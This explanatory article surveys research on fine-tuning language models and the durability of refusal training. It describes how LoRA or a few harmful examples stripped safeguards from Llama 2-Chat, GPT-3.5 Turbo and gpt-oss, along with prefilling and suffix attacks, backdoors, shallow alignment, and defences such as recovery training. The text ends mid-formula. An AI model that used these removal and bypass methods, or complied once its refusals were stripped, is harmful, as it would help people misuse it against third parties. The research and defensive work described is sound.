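# Where fine-tuning changes a language model and how long the resulting behavior lasts

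## How fine-tuning changes a model and what it means for a behavior to last

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text by training on a very large collection of documents. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, to specialize a model in law or programming, or to teach it to decline requests for help with weapons or fraud. Each round of training changes some of the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output. Developers can let every weight change (full fine-tuning) or limit the change to certain layers, certain matrices or a small added update.

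Confining fine-tuning to a small part of the model saves memory and money, which is much of why it is popular. It also raises a safety concern, because a behavior that depends on a small part of the model may be easier for other people to remove or bypass, or may appear where nobody wanted it. Most of the evidence concerns refusal of harmful requests, since researchers can trigger and count refusals fairly easily.

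### Layers, hidden states and seven matrices

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and what a layer passes on for a token is that token's hidden state at that depth. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the rule for Meta's Llama models, whose design many other open models follow:

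new hidden state = old hidden state + F(normalized old hidden state)

Here F is the computation of one block. Each layer contains two blocks, attention and an MLP. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

The attention part moves information between tokens using four weight matrices. The query and key matrices produce vectors, and how well these match determines how much one token draws on each earlier one. The value matrix produces the content that moves, and the output matrix writes the result back into the hidden state. The MLP part handles each token separately using three matrices. The gate and up matrices each expand the vector, the model multiplies the two expansions number by number, and the down matrix shrinks the product to the original size. Confined fine-tuning of Llama-type models usually targets these seven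 matrices, according to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and an MLP expansion to 14,336.

Each block adds its output to the hidden state, so *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the hidden state as a running sum that all layers read from and write to. Whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it. Changing the weights of a single layer can therefore alter the input of every layer above it, and a later layer can cancel an earlier layer's contribution even if the earlier layer's weights are unchanged.

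### A small update to a large matrix

The most common way to confine fine-tuning is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It leaves an original weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product serves as the update:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B is m by r and A is r by n. The rank r is a small number the user picks, and α is a constant that sets the size of the update. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model.

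The query matrix in each layer of Llama 3 8B is 4,096 by 4,096, and full fine-tuning adjusts all 16.8 million of its numbers. At rank 16, LoRA instead trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many. An adapter, meaning the whole set of B and A matrices, has roughly 42 million numbers if it covers all seven weight matrices in each of the 32 layers, which is about half a percent of the model's size.

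Users can keep an adapter in a separate file or merge it into the weights by adding BA to the original matrix. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA recovers the original matrix, which lets an operator swap one adapter for another. This matters for safety because anyone who holds the adapter can remove a good behavior it introduced as easily as a bad one.

Rank needs a little more explanation, and the tool for it is singular value decomposition. It splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which picks out one direction in the input, stretches it by a certain amount (the singular value) and sends it to one direction in the output. Consider the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It turns the vector (1, 1) into (4, 4) and the vector (1, −1) into (2, −2), so its singular values are 4 and 2. The two pieces are

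- rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), with singular value 4
- rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with singular value 2

and they add up to the original matrix. The rank is the number of pieces with a singular value above zero, here two. A rank-one LoRA update could reproduce the first piece exactly, as the column (1, 1) times the row (2, 2), but never the whole matrix. The decomposition also puts the pieces in order of strength, so someone who wants to undo an update with little editing can start by deleting its strongest piece. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, used the same tool to show that LoRA tends to add strong directions foreign to the original matrix, where full fine-tuning mostly adjusts directions already there.

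*LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the MLP matrices alone, even with about the same number of trained values. The best learning rate (the size of each training step) was about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. An experiment that uses the same rate for both may therefore be comparing a well-tuned method with a badly tuned one, and any difference in safety could come from that mismatch in tuning.

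### Teaching refusal and scoring it

Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with written answers. At each token of the answer, training adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct next token more probable, given the prompt and the answer so far. In preference training, people or another model judge which of the model's own outputs are better or safer, and training makes outputs of that kind more likely, often by reinforcement learning. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes preference training as the most common safety procedure at the time. Both methods specify what the model should output but not which weights should produce it, so researchers have to search the trained model to find where refusal comes from.

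Researchers first have to measure refusal, and they do this in two ways. The simpler way is phrase matching, in which a script searches each answer for stock wording such as "I cannot fulfill your request". Lermen and colleagues did this and, for one set of 886 answers, also had a person read every answer and add the refusals the script had missed. The other way is to use a judge model, which is a classifier or second language model that rates each answer as harmful or not. Phrase matching naturally gives a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model explicitly declines. A judge model gives an attack success rate, the share that get a harmful response, although some studies count every non-refusal as a success.

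These rates need not add up to 100%. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of scoring to 91,090 answers, and the results differed for 9,653, a little over a tenth. In 92% of those cases, the answer contained no refusal phrase, but Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, rated it safe. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such an answer. A model asked for fake news writes a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false, which a phrase matcher counts as a successful attack.

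Automated graders can make errors in either direction. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a model that said in French that it could not give out a password but gave it out in the same answer. The judge model scored the attack as a failure. In tests by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs.

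Wan and colleagues ran eight scorers on identical outputs from two Llama models under attack. The main attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on the older model and 5.0% on the newer one according to one person's labels, while the automated estimates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two of the scorers gave opposite results for which model was more vulnerable. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. When a judge rated answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if every score of 3 or more counted as a success and 1.3% if only 5s did.

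Llama Guard, which many fine-tuning studies rely on, seems to err toward finding harm. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared its judgments with those of two human raters on 97 answers. Llama Guard agreed with the raters on 94.8% of them, and all five of its errors counted a failed attack as a success. Errors of that size hardly matter when a fine-tuned model complies with nine harmful requests in ten, but they matter a great deal when a defense is said to have cut that rate to a few percent.

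### Removal, bypass and wrong generalization

A safety behavior can fail in several ways, and a fix for one may do nothing for another.

Removal means that later training or weight editing deletes a behavior. For example, the Llama 2-Chat models that Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned complied with harmful requests that the original models had declined, with no special wording in the prompt. A behavior's durability is how much further training or weight editing it survives.

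In a bypass, the behavior is still intact, but some input or another pathway through the model avoids it. The usual example is a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model complies with a request it would otherwise decline. The model refuses again when the request is made without the jailbreak, which gives a rough practical test for telling bypass from removal. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) similarly distinguishes attacks through the input from changes to the weights, and treats weight changes as a problem only for models with public weights. That is a little too narrow, because customers can also change a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, as Lee and colleagues point out.

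A safeguard that withstands fine-tuning can still be bypassed by other means. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) examined models with safeguards built to withstand harmful fine-tuning. Well-known attacks that involved no fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case.

A fine-tuned behavior generalizes wrongly when it spreads too far or not far enough. For example, a model may refuse only the phrasings it saw in training, or it may refuse harmless requests, such as how to kill a computer process. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) studied overly broad refusal in models trained on two copying tasks and then taught to refuse one of them. Some refused the other task too, and the study traces this to internal mechanisms that the two tasks share.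 The loss of a behavior can also spread. Lermen and colleagues' model also became more willing to comply with copyright requests, although their training data included none.

### Where a behavior sits, and how researchers look for it

In this literature, "where" can mean depth in the network, as in the claim that a band of middle layers distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. It can also mean the part of the weights that carries a change, described by which modules are involved (such as the attention or MLP matrices) and how many independent directions the change has within them (its rank). Finally, it can mean position in the answer, since refusal training may alter mainly the first few tokens the model writes, a pattern called shallow alignment. These meanings are independent. For example, a rank-one update can touch all 32 layers of a model, and a change to one layer can affect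 every token of an answer.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear probe, a common tool for examining a model's internal representations. The researcher collects hidden states at one layer for two kinds of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If it sorts new prompts correctly, the hidden states at that layer contain the distinction in a form that a weighted sum can detect.

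The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. AUROC does not depend on the classification threshold, so a probe with a high AUROC can still classify many prompts incorrectly. Lee and colleagues trained probes on six intact models, then applied the same probes after harmful fine-tuning had destroyed refusal. AUROC stayed between 0.750 and 0.995 across 72 tests, but in 49 of them the original threshold classified at most 60% of prompts correctly. Fine-tuning had shifted the scores, so the threshold no longer fell between the two groups.

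A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept probes as evidence that information is present and as a source of hypotheses, but not as proof of cause or of safety. For example, Lee and colleagues found that base models with no safety training separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as their safety-trained versions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined an image model that counts objects. A probe could accurately read the count from some hidden states that had no influence on the model's answer, but could barely read it from others that did influence the answer.

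Researchers have to intervene on a model to test what causes its behavior, and the standard method is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the second while overwriting the values at one place with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, that place carries information about the landmark. Repeating this layer by layer shows where in the model that information is carried.

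For refusal, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses a harmful and a harmless prompt and measures how strongly the model favors its likeliest refusal token over its likeliest compliance token. The effect of a patch is

(patched score − harmful score) / (harmless score − harmful score)

so 0 means that the patch changed nothing and 1 means that the model now responds as it would to the harmless prompt. With invented scores of 6 for the harmful prompt, −4 for the harmless one and 1 after patching, the effect is (1 − 6) / (−4 − 6), or one half.

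Patching also works between two versions of a model. Lee and colleagues gave the same text to an intact model and a compromised one, and replaced the compromised model's hidden state at one layer with the intact model's, for the prompt and for every token of the answer. If the compromised model refuses again, its later layers can still produce refusal when they receive input from the intact model.

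That result does not single out layer 15, because the hidden state there depends on all the layers before it, and restoring it repairs everything up to that depth at once. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish patches that restore a behavior, which show that the patched values are sufficient, from patches that break it, which show that they are necessary. The two tests can disagree. If either of two components can produce the behavior alone, restoring one brings the behavior back, but breaking one changes nothing because the other still produces it. Even when patching correctly locates a behavior, it may not reveal the best place to intervene. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work on editing facts in language models, in which edits worked best at a different layer from the one patching had identified.

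## Low-rank fine-tuning that removed refusal from Llama 2-Chat

Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 describes how the company trained the chat version to refuse harmful requests and how testers tried to get around the refusals. It does not discuss what happens if someone downloads the weights and keeps training them. Lermen and colleagues tested this later that year on the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-Chat. They used LoRA to fine-tune the models on machine-generated harmful instructions paired with compliant answers. Generating the data and renting a single GPU cost less than $200 in total.

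Lermen and colleagues' main test had 783 harmful requests in seven categories, including hacking, harassment and misinformation. The original 70B model refused 744 and the fine-tuned one refused 5, with no more than two refusals in any category. The fine-tuned model also refused 5 of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public test set. A simple jailbreak prompt was much less effective, as the original models still refused 35% to 55% of AdvBench requests.

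Fine-tuning seemed to leave the model's knowledge intact. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, rose from 0.62 to 0.63, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, rose from 0.82 to 0.83. Lermen and colleagues also removed refusals from Mixtral, an open model with a different design, and its score on each test fell by less than one percentage point.

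A small update can remove refusal from a large model while the model keeps its knowledge. The experiment does not show that LoRA is especially good at this, because Lermen and colleagues did not compare it with full fine-tuning. They also limited only the attack to a small update, so the experiment does not test whether a safety behavior is easier to remove when developers installed it with a small update.

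A person checked the script's refusal count for the fine-tuned 70B model, which makes the scoring more reliable than phrase matching alone. The script counted the original model's 744 refusals without such a check, so if it missed any, the real drop was larger than reported. But a refusal count does not measure how accurate or useful the harmful answers were.

Both exams are multiple-choice, so Lermen and colleagues may well have missed a loss of capability in open-ended answers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research organization FAR.AI, later used fine-tuning to remove refusals from Llama 3 models. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, but a judge model typically rated the answers to harmless open-ended trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse. The loss was smaller in larger models.

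The researchers withheld their weights, data and exact method. They urged developers to test models against this kind of fine-tuning before release, because nobody can take back published weights. They also suggested that defenders pursue the modest goal of guaranteeing that a model withstands LoRA up to a certain rank.

### How few examples it takes

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) looked at how little data an attacker needs. They trained all the weights of Llama 2-Chat 7B and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's paid service. GPT-4 then rated the answers to 330 prohibited requests from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers rated 5.

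| Model | Before | 10 harmful examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 91.8 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.3 | 50.0 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents. On Llama, the ten-example run updated the weights five times. Qi and colleagues took this as a sign that safety training makes fairly superficial changes to a model. That is a reasonable guess, but we can't tell from the speed of removal alone where in the model those changes are.

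Filtering the training data would not have stopped every attack. Fine-tuning on ten conversations that had no harmful content but taught the model to adopt an obedient persona raised the harmfulness rate to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and as high as 72.1% for Llama. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of the ten. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, also weakened refusal in both models.

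An appendix to the same paper compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, which Lermen and colleagues did not do. With 100 harmful examples, Llama's harmfulness rate was 80.6% after LoRA and 80.0% after full fine-tuning, a difference of two requests out of 330. Qi and colleagues had searched for good settings for each method, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to have masked a large difference. Prefix tuning is also a confined method, since it leaves the weights unchanged and learns extra vectors for the attention layers to use, but it produced a rate of only 42.4%.

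LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on Alpaca, at 25.2% against 16.1%, but the LoRA run used a batch size of 16 and the full run used 128. When Qi and colleagues repeated full fine-tuning with a batch size of 16, the rate rose to 23.6%, five requests fewer than with LoRA. Most of the gap could therefore come from batch size. When they also raised the learning rate, full fine-tuning reached 46.4%.

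Qi and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers by phrase matching as well as with GPT-4. When the model was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, phrase matching counted 90.9% of its answers as harmful, and GPT-4 gave 91.8% the top harmfulness score. When it was fine-tuned on Alpaca, the figures were 44.6% and 31.8%. This comparison helps in judging the earlier Llama result, because the two methods nearly agreed when the model had lost almost all refusal, as Lermen and colleagues' model had, but not when the loss was partial.

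### A comparison in which LoRA came out less safe

Some evidence from vision-language models does point to a difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Developers often build these models by connecting an image encoder to an existing chat model and then fine-tuning the chat model on images and text. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) examined LLaVA-v1.5, which was built this way from the chat model Vicuna and has LoRA and fully fine-tuned versions trained on the same data.

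Zong and colleagues gave the models harmful requests as text without images and counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. The LoRA versions did worse at both sizes. Llama Guard then flagged 247 items in the training data as unsafe, a few hundredths of a percent of the total. They removed these items and trained both versions again. The table shows attack success rates in percent on AdvBench and on the 200 unsafe prompts of XSTest, which also checks for overly broad refusal.

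| Test and model size | Vicuna | Full, original data | LoRA, original data | Full, cleaned data | LoRA, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, 7B | 3.3 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| AdvBench, 13B | 0.4 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| XSTest, 7B | 9.5 | 26.5 | 31.0 | 22.5 | 21.5 |
| XSTest, 13B | 5.5 | 10.0 | 14.5 | 6.5 | 10.5 |

Zong and colleagues suggest that because LoRA learns more effectively from small datasets, it learned the few harmful examples more readily and overwrote more of the earlier safety training. When those examples were removed, the two methods had about the same results.

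The results fit this explanation only partly. On XSTest at 13B, the gap was nine prompts before the cleaning and eight after it. The fit is even less clear under rescoring with Llama Guard. On those scores, the fully fine-tuned 7B model did worse on AdvBench after the cleaning (9.4%, up from 6.9%), and the small gap between the methods on AdvBench at 13B did not change.

The comparison also changed both the data and the training run. The models trained on the original data were the official releases, while Zong and colleagues trained the cleaned versions themselves. The comparison includes no retrained model with the harmful items left in. With one model for each method and size, an effect of the data is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs. The batch-size result from Qi and colleagues shows that training settings alone can produce a difference this large.

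The runs on 100 harmful examples also test fairly directly whether LoRA absorbs small harmful datasets more readily, and the two methods tied. But those runs used only harmful examples, whereas the LLaVA data had a few harmful items mixed with a great many ordinary ones.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, offer a reason to expect that the kind of bad data matters. Take one layer at the start of training, with input x for one example and x′ for another. A training step on the first example changes the layer's output for the second in proportion to how far the two inputs overlap:

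- full fine-tuning: x · x′
- LoRA: (Ax) · (Ax′)

In LoRA, the thin matrix A shrinks the input to r numbers. If two inputs differ only in directions that A discards, the LoRA update at this stage is the same for both. That makes it harder to plant a backdoor, which makes a trigger phrase switch the model to an answer the attacker chose, because the update has to separate text with the trigger from text without it. Randomly mislabeled examples do damage by interfering with correct ones, and a low rank worsens that interference.

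The main experiments supported this. Liang and colleagues trained BERT-large, an older text-classification model, on six two-way classification tasks. LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning when they flipped labels at random, but it resisted backdoors better on most tasks.

The harmful items in the LLaVA data were probably more like a backdoor than like random errors, since they consistently paired one sort of request with compliance. If so, these experiments count slightly against Zong and colleagues' explanation, but classifying sentences is very different from refusing requests, so this is weak evidence. It is still unclear why the LoRA versions of LLaVA were less safe. Retraining both versions several times with the harmful items left in would help a lot in finding out.

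### What developers test before releasing weights

By mid-2025, leading developers of open models had published little about how their models behaved after deliberate fine-tuning. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reviewed their reports and found that Meta generally gave no figures for its Llama models' dangerous capabilities. Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 included a short safety test, apparently without any attempt to remove the safeguards, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for its R1 model.

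In August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI went considerably further with the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. The exercise assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, compared with the $200 that Lermen and colleagues had spent.

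Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On a set of outside biology tests, the two were about equal on average. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and gpt-oss did not outperform o3 on any test. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

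After the 2023 experiments, it is sensible to assume that refusal will be lost and to test what the model can do without it. The comparison with other models is still debatable, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models and so probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could add up to a serious risk even if each passes a comparison with its predecessors.

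Testing the released model remains a large part of safety evaluation. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models with 0.9 to 375 billion weights. Its safety evaluation scores 16,458 answers from each model on 88 chat tasks. It also runs 311 tasks in which the models act as agents, some with malicious requests or instructions hidden in the material the agent reads. These tests help people who run the models as released, but they cannot predict how a model will respond after someone trains it to comply.

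### Larger and newer models

Larger models have not been more resistant to safeguard removal. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* covers Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion, and removal worked at every size. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests. After removal, which included fine-tuning on just 51 harmful examples, compliance reached as much as 95%.

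The toolkit estimates danger by multiplying a model's compliance rate by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. If both complied with 95% of requests, their scores would be 0.52 and 0.81. The difference in score between the original model and the version without refusal therefore grows with model size largely because larger models are more accurate on the test, not necessarily because their refusals are easier to remove.

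The score is a rough proxy. The questions have four options, so a model that always complied and guessed at random would get 0.25. The knowledge questions are also harmless in themselves, and a model may be worse at giving practical help with an attack than at answering them.

Newer safety training has not solved the problem either, as the near-total loss of refusal in gpt-oss shows. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning attacks. Fine-tuning on data that contained jailbreaks was usually the most damaging. Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave opposite results on whether a model's assistant version resisted tampering better than its base version. Safeguards designed to withstand tampering also mostly failed.

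## Refusal training that changes mainly the first few words of an answer

In the 2023 experiments, five weight updates on ten harmful examples were enough to undo much of Llama 2-Chat's refusal training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training changes a model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the probabilities for later tokens close to the base model's. They call this shallow alignment. It would explain why refusal is easy to bypass once an answer has begun to comply, and why a small amount of fine-tuning can remove it.

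### Measuring the change at each token

At every position in an answer, a model gives each possible next token a probability. KL divergence measures how far two models' probabilities differ at that position:

D = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p(v) is the aligned model's probability for token v, q(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the two models assign the same probabilities, D is 0. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, and the base model does the reverse, D is about 1.76. If the aligned model gives 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model gives 0.5 to each, D is only 0.02.

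Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each of 330 prohibited requests. They fed these answers to the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and computed D at each token, given all the tokens before it. In both families, D was much higher over the first few tokens than later. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found a similar curve for Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 further in.

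The later value is well above zero, so training changes later tokens somewhat. The curve also reflects more than refusal, because a chat model differs from its base model in tone and formatting as well as safety. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same decline outside safety. Their next experiment tests refusal more directly.

### A base model that starts with an apology

Refusals begin in very similar ways. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the 330 requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the same model on a different set of 50 harmful requests in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* and found that all of its refusals began with the token "I".

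Qi and colleagues took base models, which have had no safety training, started the models' answers with such phrases, and let them continue. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 rated as harmful.

| Model | No set opening | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B base | 68.6 | 14.4 | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-7B chat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
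| Gemma-7B base | 85.4 | 14.1 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-7B chat | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the longest phrase, the base models were almost as safe as the chat models. They had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who apologize and say they cannot do something rarely go on to do it. A base model can follow this pattern without recognizing that a request is harmful, and the same opening would probably stop it from answering many harmless requests too.

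*Beyond Token Positions* (2026) reports a related result for diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. A refusal phrase at the start again made the base model refuse. But tokens that the model settled in the early passes also strongly affected safety, even when they stood later in the answer.

### Why training settles on the opening

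The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can make the whole answer unlikely by reducing only the probability of the first token.

Suppose a model starts every answer with either "Sure" or "I". In this invented example, it starts with "Sure" 80% of the time. It gives a harmful answer 95% of the time after "Sure" and 5% of the time after "I", so the overall rate of harmful answers is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05, or 77%. If training reduces the probability of "Sure" to 1% and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls to 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%. The model looks much improved on an ordinary safety test, but it still gives a harmful answer 95% of the time if someone else supplies the word "Sure".

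Qi and colleagues point out that neither of the usual training methods penalizes a model for changing mainly the first few words of its answer. People don't naturally write answers that begin to help with a crime and then refuse, so supervised fine-tuning includes no such examples. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training has almost no chance to correct what follows one. Gu and colleagues add that many training methods penalize large departures from the original model, which favors changing a few tokens over changing the whole answer.

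*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical reason why refusal training mainly changes the first few words. In supervised fine-tuning, the pressure to raise the correct token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If p is 0.02 for the first word of a refusal, the pressure is 0.98. If p is 0.95 for a later word, because the base model can easily continue a refusal, the pressure is only 0.05. The paper proves that when the base model is nearly certain of the later tokens and the training steps are small enough, the probabilities of those tokens stay close to the base model's throughout training.

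Their measurements support a weaker version of that assumption. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but Lyu and colleagues describe values around 0.5 as high for ordinary language. At 0.5, half of the maximum pressure remains. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to expect training to affect early tokens more than later ones, but not to expect it to leave later ones unchanged.

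### How a shallow refusal fails

If refusal depends on the opening, a model given the start of a harmful answer should continue it. Qi and colleagues tested this by supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The attack success rate was 42.1% with 5 tokens and 57.0% with 40. People who run an open model can easily supply the start of an answer, and some closed models have also let users do so.

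*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied the same kind of attack on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose refusal rate fell from 100% to 3%. Kwon then added back the direction in the hidden states that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, at layer 12, while the model wrote. Adding it over the first half of a short stretch of the answer restored 42% of refusals, about as many as adding it over the whole stretch. Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it at the first token alone restored 9%. At least in this model, the part of the answer that matters most for refusal is short but longer than one word.

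Kwon also found that a base model without safety training continued a harmful opening through much the same mechanism. This suggests that the attack mostly exploits a model's ordinary tendency to continue text and doesn't need to disable a special safety mechanism.

Fine-tuning also affects the start of an answer most. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured the size of the gradient (the signal that determines each weight update) at every token position. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens, and the model's probabilities changed most there as a result. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

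Harmless data also produced large gradients on the first few words, because the chat model strongly favored openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new data went straight to the answer. Qi and colleagues suggest that correcting this mismatch disturbs the refusal openings as a side effect. Consistent with this, training on a dataset of dialogue summaries raised the attack success rate to 22.1% within ten updates, and after more than 600 updates the rate had risen only to 25.5%.

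### Training on answers that recover

The first remedy from Qi and colleagues is to train the model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Each example has a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Training shows the model the first k tokens of h and teaches it to continue with r, while a second term preserves its answers to harmless requests:

loss = α · [−log P(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + (1 − α) · [−log P(y′ | x′)]

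Here x′ is a harmless request and y′ is the original model's answer to it. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2. They set k to 0 in half of the cases, which gives an ordinary refusal, and to a random number from 1 to 100 in the other half. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further this way, using 256 harmful requests.

The divergence from the base model rose over the later tokens of harmful answers, as intended. The table shows attack success rates in percent. The suffix attack searches for text that, when added to the request, makes a compliant opening likely. The sampling attack generates many answers under different settings and keeps the most harmful one.

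| Attack and test set | Original model | Recovery-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful start of 5 tokens, HEx-PHI | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Harmful start of 40 tokens, HEx-PHI | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Suffix, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Sampling, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Sampling, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

Recovery training slightly lowered scores on a general test of helpfulness, where the share of answers preferred to those of an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. On HEx-PHI, the set of 330 prohibited requests, attacks using harmful starts had the lowest success rates after recovery training. They most closely resemble the training data, and all the starts tested fell within the 100-token range used in training. The suffix attack still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests.

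### Restraining the first five tokens

The second remedy changes how someone fine-tunes an aligned model. For each answer y, Qi and colleagues replace the ordinary loss with

loss = −Σ (2/β_t) log σ( β_t · log( P_new(y_t) / P_aligned(y_t) ) )

The sum runs over token positions t, and both probabilities depend on the request and the answer so far. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β_t sets how strongly the loss limits changes to the model at position t. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest.

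The effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight:

w_t = 2σ( β_t · log( P_aligned(y_t) / P_new(y_t) ) )

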